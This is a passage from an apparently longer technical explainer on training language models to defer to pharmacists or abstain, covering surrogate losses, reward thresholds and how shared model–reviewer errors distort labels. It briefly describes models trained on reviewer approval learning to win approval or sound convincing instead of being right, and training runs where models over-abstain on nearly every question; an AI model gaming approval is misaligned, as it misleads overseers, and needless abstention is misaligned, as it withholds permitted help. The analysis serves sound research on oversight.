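The meta-model therefore cost 43% less than the single feature, not 71%, and only 7% less than never asking a human. The double credit also encourages too many reviews. If reviewers never err, a review at this price lowers the expected cost only when the chance of an error is above 64%, but under the formula it appears to do so from 32%. Bachar and colleagues also give costs for other price ratios, but the costs for GPT-4o-mini fall and then rise as reviews become more expensive, which can't happen under their formula.

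At the pharmacy's fee of 0.05, the same decisions would have cost about 52 with the meta-model and 50 with the single feature. This comparison isn't fair, because each policy would use a different threshold at that fee. Still, the meta-model's main advantage was avoiding needless reviews, which is worth more when human time is expensive.

The meta-model estimates only *a*, and its threshold is set as if the reviewer were never wrong. A pharmacy would have to pair it with an estimate of *b*, since Noorani and colleagues found that knowing when a weak model fails is not the same as knowing when someone else would do better. The inconclusive answers may also be useful. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases that lack evidence to senior reviewers and using gaps in the definitions to improve the guidelines.

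### Training the answerer and the policy together

The methods so far keep the answering model fixed. Training it jointly with the deferral model lets it specialize. If the pharmacists are excellent on herbal remedies, a small model could use its limited capacity to learn about painkillers and defer questions about herbal remedies to them.

The natural aim is to minimize the errors of the whole system, but an error count changes in jumps, and training a neural network requires a quantity that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore use a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute whose minimum should lead to the same decisions. The one that Mozannar and Sontag proposed treats deferral as an extra class. For a yes-or-no question, the network has three outputs, *p*(yes), *p*(no) and *p*(defer), which add up to 1. If *y* is the reference label and *h* is the reviewer's answer, the loss on one case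 is:

loss = −log *p*(*y*) − [*h* = *y*] log *p*(defer)

The first term is the usual loss for a classifier, which grows as the probability of the correct answer shrinks. The bracket in the second term equals 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if she was wrong, so this term rewards deferral only on cases she got right. Because the outputs must add up to 1, the two terms compete on those cases. On cases she got wrong, only the first term remains, and the network learns to answer. The network defers when *p*(defer) is at least as large as every other output.

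To find the outputs that minimize the loss, consider questions that look the same to the network. Let *q*(*y*) again be the chance that answer *y* is correct. The average loss is then:

−Σ *q*(*y*) log *p*(*y*) − *b* log *p*(defer)

The values of *q* add up to 1, so the weights on the logarithms add up to 1 + *b*. A sum of this form is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight:

*p*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) / (1 + *b*)

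*p*(defer) = *b* / (1 + *b*)

Suppose "yes" is correct for 70% of these questions and "no" for 30%, and the reviewer is right on 90%. Dividing these three probabilities by 1.9 gives 0.37 for "yes", 0.16 for "no" and 0.47 for deferring, so the network defers. All three outputs have the same denominator, so the network defers exactly when *b* is at least as large as the largest *q*. This is the best rule when reviews are free. In this example the reviewer must have side information, because nobody who saw only the question could be right more than 70% of the time.

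A more general version of the loss weights each output by how much smaller that action's penalty was than the largest penalty. The pharmacy could use this version to include the fee and add a fourth output for abstaining. For the herbal tea question, minimizing this loss gives 0.26 to the likelier answer, 0.18 to the other, 0.25 to deferring and 0.31 to abstaining, so the network correctly abstains.

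Joint training helps most when the answering model can't do well on every kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 random datasets, each with two groups of cases and a simulated expert who was good at one group. Joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than comparing two confidences, using simple linear models and a version of the loss that didn't require the classifier to fit cases the expert got right. With only 2,000 photographs to train on, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for comparing confidences. On the tweets, the difference was only half a percentage point. A large language model that already knows something about most topics presumably has less to gain than a small classifier.

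Joint training also needs a lot of data. Bary and colleagues found that earlier studies used between 700 and 179,200 labelled examples, often several thousand. Techniques like Ramgolam and colleagues' reduce the number of expert answers needed, but not the number of reference labels.

### Repairs to the loss

The pharmacy needs the value of *b*, not just whether it is larger than *a*, because both the fee and the choice to abstain depend on that value. In principle it can recover *b* from the network's output by dividing *p*(defer) by 1 − *p*(defer). In the example, 0.474 / 0.526 = 0.90. But if *p*(defer) is above one half, the result is more than 1, so it can't be a probability. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this happened on 39.4% of test images in an experiment with a simulated expert.

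They replaced the single set of competing outputs with separate yes-or-no predictions, one for each class and one for whether the expert will be right. The last prediction estimates *b* and always lies between 0 and 1. On the same images, the gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy averaged 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the original loss even with its estimates capped at 1. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the new loss still leads to the best policy. Its drawback is that the class probabilities no longer add up to 1.

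The original loss has another problem when the network is not flexible enough. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, created artificial data that a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together handle without a single error. None of the earlier methods that they tried came close to finding that pair. The original loss can fail here because its first term keeps penalizing the network for wrong answers on cases that it defers. Their replacement is:

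loss = −2 log( *p*(*y*) + [*h* = *y*] *p*(defer) )

Suppose the reviewer is right and the network gives 0.05 to the correct answer and 0.94 to deferring. The original loss is 3.06, nearly all of it from the first term, even though deferring is a good choice. The new loss is 0.02, so the network no longer has to learn to answer questions it will defer anyway.

The new loss got close to zero error on the artificial data. On a noisier version with 1,000 training examples, where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, its error rate was 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method. An exact search reached 11.2% but is too slow for large datasets. On real data, the new loss did about as well as the best alternative. Because the network learns to defer some questions, it may answer those questions poorly, which matters when no pharmacist is available.

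Mozannar and colleagues left open whether a loss could work both for limited networks and for arbitrarily flexible ones. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that one could. Mao and colleagues (2025) then extended the guarantees to several experts and to two-stage training, which keeps the answering model fixed and trains only the policy. A pharmacy that rents its language model would need two-stage training. Most of this work assumes that a reviewer's accuracy stays constant, as Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. The guarantees also assume that the reference labels are correct.

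### When reviewers' answers replace the truth

Outcomes and panel verdicts are scarce, so the pharmacy might use pharmacists' answers for *y* as well as for *h*. The network then learns to predict what a pharmacist would say, and *s*(*y*), the share of pharmacists who give each answer, replaces *q*(*y*). Suppose 70% of pharmacists would answer "yes" to a question and 30% "no".

If the same pharmacist supplies both *y* and *h*, *b* is 1, and the outputs are 0.35 for "yes", 0.15 for "no" and 0.50 for deferring. Deferral gets half of the total on every question, and the answers share the other half. Without a fee, the network therefore defers whenever the label is uncertain. With a fee of 0.05, it answers only if more than 95% of pharmacists would give the same answer, as would a policy based on raw disagreement.

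The result reverses if a second, interchangeable pharmacist supplies *y* and neither pharmacist has side information. The two then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Dividing by 1.58 gives 0.44 for "yes", 0.19 for "no" and 0.37 for deferring, so the network answers "yes".

| Source of the reference label | Reviewer's apparent accuracy | Yes | No | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
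| True outcome, reviewer has side information | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.47 | Defer |
| The same reviewer | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | Defer |
| A second reviewer, no side information | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 | Answer |

The network would reach the same decision with any other split of opinion. Let *s*ₘₐₓ be the share of pharmacists who give the most popular answer. No share is larger than *s*ₘₐₓ, and the shares add up to 1, so:

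Σ *s*(*y*)² ≤ Σ *s*(*y*) *s*ₘₐₓ = *s*ₘₐₓ

The left side is the chance that two pharmacists agree, and the right side is the chance that a pharmacist agrees with a network that always gives the most popular answer. The network matches a randomly chosen pharmacist at least as often as a colleague does. The two sides are equal only when the pharmacists are unanimous or split evenly among the answers they give. Even then, a tiny penalty for deferring makes answering the better choice, so an ideal predictor of reviewers never defers.

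Corrected disagreement, the score from Noorani and colleagues, avoids this result only because the language model is fixed. The score can be positive when a fixed model gives an unpopular answer. Joint training on reviewers' labels teaches the network to give the popular answer, so it defers less often as it learns that answer better.

A panel doesn't solve the problem if its members know no more than the pharmacist on duty. If three other pharmacists vote, the majority says "yes" 78.4% of the time, and the pharmacist on duty agrees with the majority only 61% of the time, so the network answers instead of deferring. But if she is one of the three voters, she agrees with the majority 79.0% of the time. This is just above 78.4%, so without a penalty for deferring, the network defers to her purely because of her own vote. Mozannar and colleagues stress that the label and the reviewer's answer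 must be separate even when both come from people. In their example, the label is the consensus of at least three radiologists, and the reviewer is a radiologist who took no part in it.

Without side information, an ideal network wouldn't defer even if it had learned from true labels. A pharmacist's chance of being right is then Σ *q*(*y*)*s*(*y*), which can't exceed the largest *q*(*y*), the network's own chance of being right. Not deferring is therefore justified. If the network has learned from reviewers' labels instead, it is only sure to agree with pharmacists at least as often as another pharmacist would. Suppose 80% of pharmacists say "yes" to a question and the correct answer is "no". The network says "yes" and is always wrong. With the pharmacy's penalties, the true expected loss is 1 for answering, 0.85 for deferring and 0.30 for abstaining. Measured against the labels, however,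 the expected loss for answering is only 0.20, so the network answers, and nothing in the data suggests that it should have abstained.

Deferral becomes worthwhile again when reviewers have side information. In the antibiotic example, "yes" and "no" are equally common, but two pharmacists who read the same kidney test always agree. The network outputs 0.25 for "yes", 0.25 for "no" and 0.50 for deferring, so it is right to defer. If reviewers agree with each other more often than any single answer would agree with them, they must be using information that the network doesn't have. But they may be using it wrongly. The outputs would be the same if all the pharmacists misread the test in the same way.

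Some systems learn entirely from their own experts. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) describes one that combines the experts' predictions into a single answer, then rewards the experts who matched it and penalizes those who didn't. An expert who is right when most of the others are wrong therefore loses influence, and the experts who were wrong have more say in the next combined answer. To reduce this bias, the system starts with weights that reflect how well each expert suits the kind of case, which can help only if someone already knows which experts to trust on which cases.

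### Which labels to train on

The source of the reference label can determine, before training begins, how often the network will defer. The pharmacy should use the pharmacists' blind answers for *h*. For *y*, it should use outcomes, or verdicts from a panel that excludes the pharmacist on duty and has more information or more time than she does.

If the panel has ruled on only 190 of the 1,000 questions, the pharmacy can use those rulings to estimate how often the language model and the pharmacists are right on a few broad kinds of question. The 190 rulings can support little more than a confidence threshold or a comparison by topic. The meta-model for videos had four times as many labels and still gave mixed results. The pharmacy can use the other 810 questions to learn what pharmacists tend to say, but not whether they are right.

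If there is no better label, it is better to get an answer from a second pharmacist who has seen the same record than to use the first pharmacist's answer twice. But the pharmacy should recognize that it would then be training a policy to agree with pharmacists.

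## Training the language model itself to abstain or ask

Instead of adding a separate policy, the pharmacy could train the language model to write "I don't know" or "ask a pharmacist" in place of an answer. To do this, the pharmacy must be able to retrain the model. It may also have to train the model again whenever it changes how it weighs errors against reviews, whereas a separate policy may only need a new threshold.

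### Fine-tuning on examples

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies. The pharmacy first has the model answer questions with known answers. If the model was right, its answer becomes the example reply. Otherwise, the example reply is "I don't know". R-Tuning is an established method of this kind. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes it as building examples around the apparent limits of a model's knowledge. With paired answers from the model and a pharmacist, the pharmacy can add a third reply, "ask a pharmacist", for questions that only the pharmacist got right. It keeps "I don't know" for questions that both got wrong.

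Each example then shows the action with the lowest loss in hindsight, but a model that imitates the examples won't necessarily choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The model is right on 80% of questions like the one about ibuprofen, so 80% of the examples for such questions show an answer. A model that gives the most common reply will answer, with an expected loss of 0.20, although deferring would have a loss of 0.10. To avoid this, the pharmacy can estimate *a* and *b* for each kind of question and use the action with the lowest expected loss in every example of that kind.

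The examples also go out of date. If the pharmacy reuses them to train a better model, that model will learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

Preference training makes a model more likely to give the better of two replies. The pharmacy could rank a right answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. But the ranking is the same whether a wrong answer is as bad as two unanswered questions or twenty, so it doesn't determine how sure the model should be before it answers.

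### Rewards and the thresholds they imply

Reinforcement learning can take the size of the difference into account. The model generates replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses *p*, and abstaining earns 0. The expected reward for answering is *a* − *p*(1 − *a*), which is positive when:

*a* > *p* / (1 + *p*)

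The threshold is 0.50 for *p* = 1, 0.75 for *p* = 3 and 0.90 for *p* = 9. The pharmacy's earlier threshold of 0.70 corresponds to a penalty of about 2.3. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, as in much reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, the threshold is 0 and abstaining never earns more on average than answering.

*TruthRL* (2025) uses a penalty of 1, which fixes the threshold at 0.50, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. Changing the reward for abstaining also changes the threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty at 1 and adjusts the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is 0.5, answering has the higher expected reward only when 2*a* − 1 is above 0.5, so the threshold is again 0.75.

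The pharmacy can add a third action, asking a pharmacist to decide. Its expected reward is *b* − *p*(1 − *b*) − *c*, where *c* is now in the same units as the reward of 1 for a right answer. The pharmacy can calculate this reward from the pharmacist's recorded blind answers, so no pharmacist has to be available during training.

The table uses *c* = 0.20, which at *p* = 3 is equivalent to the earlier fee of 0.05. It adds a question about a missed dose, which the model has a 0.92 chance of answering correctly and the pharmacist 0.95.

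| Question | *p* | Reward for answering | Reward for asking | Best choice if asking is impossible | Best choice if asking is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed dose | 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | Answer | Answer |
| | 3 | 0.68 | 0.60 | Answer | Answer |
| | 9 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Answer | Ask |
| Ibuprofen | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Answer | Ask |
| | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Answer | Ask |
| | 9 | −1.00 | 0.30 | Abstain | Ask |
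| Herbal tea | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Answer | Answer |
| | 3 | −0.60 | −0.72 | Abstain | Abstain |
| | 9 | −3.00 | −3.00 | Abstain | Abstain |

Asking is better than answering when *b* − *a* is greater than *c*/(1 + *p*). The pharmacist needs an advantage of 10 percentage points at *p* = 1, but only 2 points at *p* = 9, because the fee is then small compared with the harm of an error.

### How training can get stuck

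The right reward doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the right rule. A common training method samples several replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Suppose the penalty *p* for a wrong answer is 3, and the model gives six wrong answers and two replies of "I don't know", which earn 0. The average reward is −2.25, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more likely. *TruthRL* reports that abstention rose steadily in groups like this one. If wrong answers also earned 0, all eight rewards would be equal, and *KARL* (2026) notes that learning stops when the rewards within a group don't vary.

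The same thing happens when all eight replies are "I don't know". The model then gets no signal to start answering again, even if it now could. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) offers a theory of such failures, including what earlier researchers called an "abstention trap". The fix it proposes resembles a method that rewards a model for being right and for stating its confidence accurately.

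In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles after about 80 training steps but on only 10% by step 300, while still abstaining on more than 95% of the harder ones.

### Fewer errors, fewer answers

Telling the model about the penalty in its instructions would take fewer resources than training it. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 leading models of the time, using penalties from 1 to 100 on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

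Training had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues used difficult mathematics problems to train versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, with different penalties. They tested each version 16 times on each of 2,538 problems. The table shows results per 100 attempts, some of them calculated from the published figures. The last column applies the pharmacy's costs of 1 for an error and 0.30 for an abstention.

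| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Cost to the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 13.1 |

A penalty of 1 removed about five errors and one right answer. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 errors, but also almost 25 more right answers. At the pharmacy's prices, the most cautious version is worse than one that never abstains.

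The version trained without a penalty would have got about three-quarters of the withheld problems right. A penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 0.91, though, so a model that is 75% sure ought to abstain. That penalty is too high for the pharmacy, whose costs imply 2.3. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adapt to whatever penalty the prompt stated. It responded only weakly and did not match the versions trained for one penalty, so a pharmacy that revised its costs would probably have to retrain its model.

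Terven and colleagues had less success with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions, stating the required confidence threshold in the prompt. Across 12 runs, they varied how training grouped the replies, whether each question appeared with one threshold or several, and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold. None of these changes consistently improved the results. Each run used only 504 questions, so a longer run might have done better.

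A separate selector did help when Terven and colleagues trained a copy of the answering model to judge whether a proposed answer was right, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions. They left the answering model itself unchanged. On new questions from the same source, the selector had 30.9% coverage and a 14.5% error rate among the answers given, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a calibrated confidence filter. On a second set of questions, the selector beat the filter but scored worse than abstaining every time. A pharmacy that trains a selector on questions about painkillers should therefore test it on questions about herbal remedies before relying on it for those.

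### When "right" means "the reviewer approved"

All of these rewards depend on knowing which answers are right. If a pharmacist's approval is used to decide this, the model learns to predict approval, and a wrong answer earns the full reward of 1 whenever the pharmacist makes the same mistake. In the earlier question, the correct answer is "no", but 80% of pharmacists would say "yes" and would therefore approve that answer. With a penalty of 3, "yes" has an expected reward of 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.20, whereas it would always receive −3 if the reward were based on the true answer.

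Shared errors also make the model less cautious. Suppose reviewers approve every right answer and a share *e* of the wrong ones, and let *t* be the intended threshold, *p*/(1 + *p*). The chance of approval is *a* + *e*(1 − *a*), so answering pays when:

*a* > (*t* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

If reviewers approve 30% of wrong answers, an intended threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.64, and 0.90 becomes 0.86. If they approve more than 75% of the wrong answers to a certain kind of question, a model trained with a penalty of 3 will answer those questions even if it always gets them wrong.

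Training on human preferences can also distort the reward for abstaining, since it can treat abstention as unhelpful, as Mohamadi and colleagues note. If reviewers' ratings give "I don't know" a reward of −1 instead of 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

Pharmacists asked to approve the model's answer may be swayed by reading it, as pathology experts were in Rosbach and colleagues' study, so training on their approval may reward an answer for being convincing as well as for being right. Comparing the model's answer with one that a pharmacist gave without seeing it removes that incentive, but the model still earns full reward when the pharmacist independently makes the same error.

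### Questions that have no answer

Some questions have no right answer or can't be answered without more information, but the rewards described so far assume that every question has a right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. The questions had no known answer, rested on a false premise, depended on personal opinion or recent events, lacked necessary context, or had an unclear purpose. The researchers created some of the questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems.

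Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. The benchmark counts caveats and requests for clarification as abstention, as well as giving no answer. The main measure was the share of these questions on which the model abstained, which ranged across models and datasets from nearly 0% on one set of medical questions to nearly 100% on a set of questions with unknown answers. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones.

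Kirichenko and colleagues also took two models trained to reason at length and compared them with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, including on mathematics and science questions. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite final answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for clear-cut correct answers are partly responsible. For another model family, Tülu 3, the developers released a version after each stage of training. Fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, but reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced it.

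Search tools can have a similar effect. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. Averaging the individual models' results shows that correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 53.6% to 47.7%, a slightly smaller decline than the paper reports. Most of this decline came from one small model, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without it, the average fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

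All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. But the problem with the reward remains. If every training question has a right answer, the model is never rewarded for pointing out that a fact is missing. The pharmacy's training set should therefore include questions like the one about the antibiotic, but with the kidney test left out, and the model should be rewarded for asking about it.

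### Agents that ask in the middle of a task

An agent can have difficulty partway through a task. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds an action that lets a language model stop at any point in its reasoning, and a fallback then refuses the question or defers it. Stopping earns a fixed reward, much like the fixed rejection penalty in Chow's rule.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a method for deciding when a small "junior" model should hand a task to a stronger "senior" one. As the junior writes, the system updates an estimate, *B*, of the probability that the junior's finished answer will be right. It does this using signals such as how evenly the junior's probabilities are spread over possible next words. If *B* is 0.60, the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. A signal twice as common in successful attempts as in failed ones doubles those odds to 3 to 1, which raises *B* to 0.75.

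The simplest stopping rule compares handing over now with carrying on to the end. Let *b* be the senior's chance of being right, *c* the cost of handing over and *w* the cost of the junior's remaining work. The junior should hand over when:

*B* < *b* − *c* + *w*

If *b* is 0.95, *c* is 0.05 and *w* is 0.03, the threshold is 0.93. It falls to 0.90 by the end, when no work remains.

This rule hands over too early because it ignores what the junior could learn by writing a little more. The better version works backwards from the last step and compares handing over now with waiting for one more signal. In Shaikh's simulation, the simple rule handed over 68% of tasks, most of them at the first step, and reached 93.4% accuracy. The better version handed over 40% and reached 96.0%. Before the last step, it handed over only when *B* was below about 0.08. These accuracies are optimistic because the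 simulated senior was equally reliable on easy and hard tasks.

Shaikh also tested a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks. The junior alone solved 62.3% of them and the senior alone 80.9%. The combined system handed 37% of the tasks to the senior and solved 74.7%, while generating slightly less text than the junior did alone. Waiting for the junior to finish before deciding gave about the same accuracy but generated 41% more text than the junior alone. However, these comparisons count words from both models equally, although the senior is more than four times as large.

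The senior also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior got wrong, so handing those over could not have helped. In the simulation, Shaikh modelled confident errors by giving some failing attempts the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of failing attempts had these signals, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior handed over fewer tasks.

Agents often need advice on a task they will still complete themselves. *b* is then the agent's chance of being right after it gets help, which may be lower than the helper's own accuracy if the agent misuses the advice. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of software that decides when an agent should seek help from a person, a tool or another model. It aims to make as few requests as possible while limiting the *missed-support error*, which is the share of cases handled alone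 among those that help would have improved. If help would improve 100 tasks and the limit is 10%, the agent may handle up to 10 of them alone.

They prove that the best policy asks whenever the chance that help would improve the result is above some threshold. The system has to learn that threshold as it works, and it finds out whether help was useful only when the agent gets some. It therefore proceeds as follows:

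1. Score the task by how likely help is to improve the result.
2. If the score is above the threshold, ask for help. If not, ask anyway with a small probability, as a check.
3. If one of these checks reveals that help was useful, lower the threshold so that the agent asks more often. If help was useful on a task above the threshold, raise the threshold slightly.
4. Use the results to improve the scoring as well.

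Kiyani and colleagues tested the method with three language models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. They set the limit on missed support to match the rate when the agent decided whether to ask. With a score learned from the text of the task, the system made fewer requests than the agent did on its own in all 12 combinations of model and task. Thresholding the agent's stated confidence was less reliable and sometimes led to more requests than letting the agent decide. None of the tests used live human experts, and in mathematics, for example, a stronger model provided the help.

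The method doesn't fully suit a pharmacy, because in three of the four tasks it credits help for turning a wrong result into a right one but subtracts nothing for turning a right result into a wrong one. Help that fixes 10 answers in 100 and spoils 9 gets the same value as help that fixes 10 and spoils none. Kiyani and colleagues also suggest that when help is reliable, any change in the agent's output can count as an improvement. Pharmacists are fallible, so applying this rule to them would again treat every disagreement as an error by the model.

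Agents in everyday use already stop to ask users for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

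Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), to get passwords or access (12%), and to get approval (11%). In many of these cases, the user knew or could decide something that Claude could not, however capable it was. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Finding the questions it should have asked but didn't would require reviewing the sessions in which it kept working.

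## How shared errors distort the labels

When the model and the reviewer make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. The mistake is as easy to miss as an agent's failure to ask for help, which leaves no request for anyone to examine. If the pharmacy uses the reviewer's answers as reference labels, it will even record the mistake as a correct answer.

Suppose the model and a pharmacist each answer the pharmacy's 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 100 questions. Each is wrong alone on another 900, so they disagree on 1,800 questions, and 100 of their 8,200 agreements are wrong (1.2%). If they instead share 600 of their 1,000 errors, each is wrong alone on 400, so they disagree on only 800 questions, and 600 of their 9,200 agreements are wrong (6.5%).

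When the model is scored against the pharmacist, its measured error rate is the rate at which the two disagree. That rate falls from 18% to 8%, even though the model's true error rate is 10% in both cases and the pharmacist has not improved either. The table adds two more cases. The correlation between their errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two make exactly the same errors.

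| Shared errors | Correlation | Disagreements | Share of agreements that are wrong | Model's apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1,800 | 1.2% | 18% |
| 500 | 0.44 | 1,000 | 5.6% | 10% |
| 600 | 0.56 | 800 | 6.5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |

The pharmacist's labels contain 1,000 mistakes in every row. When the errors are independent, 900 of those mistakes cause a disagreement, so a panel that settled every disagreement would find all 900. When 600 errors are shared, the panel would find only 400 of the pharmacist's mistakes.

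The labels also give the model credit for every shared error and penalize it for every question that only the model gets right:

apparent accuracy − true accuracy = (shared errors − questions only the model gets right) / all questions

With independent errors, the difference is (100 − 900)/10,000, so the model looks 8 percentage points worse than it is. With 600 shared errors, the difference is (600 − 400)/10,000, so the model looks 2 points better than it is. With 500 shared errors, the two effects cancel, and the apparent error rate happens to be correct.

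A policy trained on these labels can miss mistakes that the model and the pharmacist share. If a policy predicted every disagreement and never answered when it expected one, it would avoid 900 of the model's 1,000 mistakes with independent errors, but only 400 with 600 shared errors. Judged by the pharmacist's labels, it would have a perfect record in both cases.

### Why abstention suffers more than deferral

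The damage from a shared error depends on the action. The table shows each action's cost for one such error, using the pharmacy's review cost of 0.05 and abstention cost of 0.30.

| Action | Cost according to the pharmacist's label | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 1 |
| Defer | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Abstain | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The wrong label lowers the losses for answering and deferring by the same amount, so deferring is still 0.05 worse. The model therefore correctly learns not to defer to this pharmacist, since she would have made the same mistake and consulting her adds to the loss. But the label also falsely implies that answering is safe. It makes abstaining appear to increase the loss by 0.30, when abstaining would have reduced it by 0.70.

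The comparison between answering and deferring has a different weakness, because the expert's labels count the model as wrong on questions that only the model gets right. In the example, the model and the pharmacist are equally accurate, so the true gain from deferring is zero. Against the pharmacist's own labels, the gain appears to be 0.18 with independent errors but only 0.08 with 600 shared ones, so sharing errors makes this comparison less misleading.

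Shared errors do little harm to the policy if they are spread thinly. Even when the model and the pharmacist are both wrong on 6.5% of the questions they agree on, answering a question they agree on has an average loss of 0.065, far less than abstaining. Shared errors do more harm when they cluster in a *shared blind spot*, a kind of case on which they are common. Suppose all 600 shared errors fall among 1,000 questions about herbal remedies, and the model and the pharmacist are both right on the other 400. The total loss is 600 for answering all 1,000, 650 for deferring and 300 for abstaining, but the loss for answering is zero when calculated from the labels.

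In this example, the model and the pharmacist never disagree about herbal remedies, but they disagree on almost 9% of the other 9,000 questions. A policy trained on their disagreements would therefore treat herbal remedies as the safest topic. If the pharmacy set it to abstain or defer more often, it would do so on herbal remedies last.

Another kind of check might be better than abstaining. Suppose a toxicologist is right about herbal remedies 95% of the time and charges 0.20 per question. Sending her all 1,000 questions would cost 250 in total, the cheapest option. But her accuracy would appear to be only 41% if it were measured against the pharmacist's labels, because she would match the label on 380 of the 400 questions the pharmacist got right and on only 30 of the 600 the pharmacist got wrong. A pharmacy that used these labels to choose its experts would therefore reject her, even though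 she could correct the labels.

### How a model and a reviewer come to share errors

Two parties can share errors without learning from each other, because some cases are harder than others. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Amoei and colleagues see the same pattern in mammography, where lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

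Suppose the model and the pharmacist are each wrong on 40% of 2,000 hard questions and 2.5% of 8,000 easy ones, and their errors on any given question are independent. Each is wrong on 1,000 questions overall, but they share 325 errors, compared with 100 if each had a 10% chance of error on every question.

Difficulty alone can't explain 600 shared errors, though. A yes-or-no question is hardest, in the ordinary sense, when the pharmacist and the model both have to guess. If they guess on 2,000 questions and never err on the rest, they share 500 errors, the most that difficulty alone can produce. To share more than half of their errors, they must do worse than guessing on some questions, or one must influence the other. By the formula above, the pharmacist's labels also start to make the model look better than it is when more than half of the errors are shared.

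People and models do worse than guessing on misleading questions, and the same wording may mislead both. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares how people and language models handle short problems about everyday situations. Changing a single word could make both more or less accurate, even though the problem seemed to require the same understanding as before. The models also closely resembled each other, even sharing mistakes that looked idiosyncratic.

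A common source can do the same. If a standard reference book gives the wrong advice about a remedy, pharmacists learn it as students, and the model learns it from the book and from what pharmacists have since written. Amoei and colleagues cite the related suggestion that a model trained on medical text may pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. Outside medicine, Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked models from four companies 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, most often by crediting a script with a feature it lacks. Nearly 44% of these errors concerned whether a script had a religious use. Fukui plausibly attributes the pattern to the models' shared text, but the study didn't ask any people the same questions.

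Reviewers pass their errors on to the model more directly when the pharmacy trains it on their approval or answers. A model that learned to copy a pharmacist perfectly would have 1,000 shared errors and an apparent error rate of zero, as in the last row of the first table.

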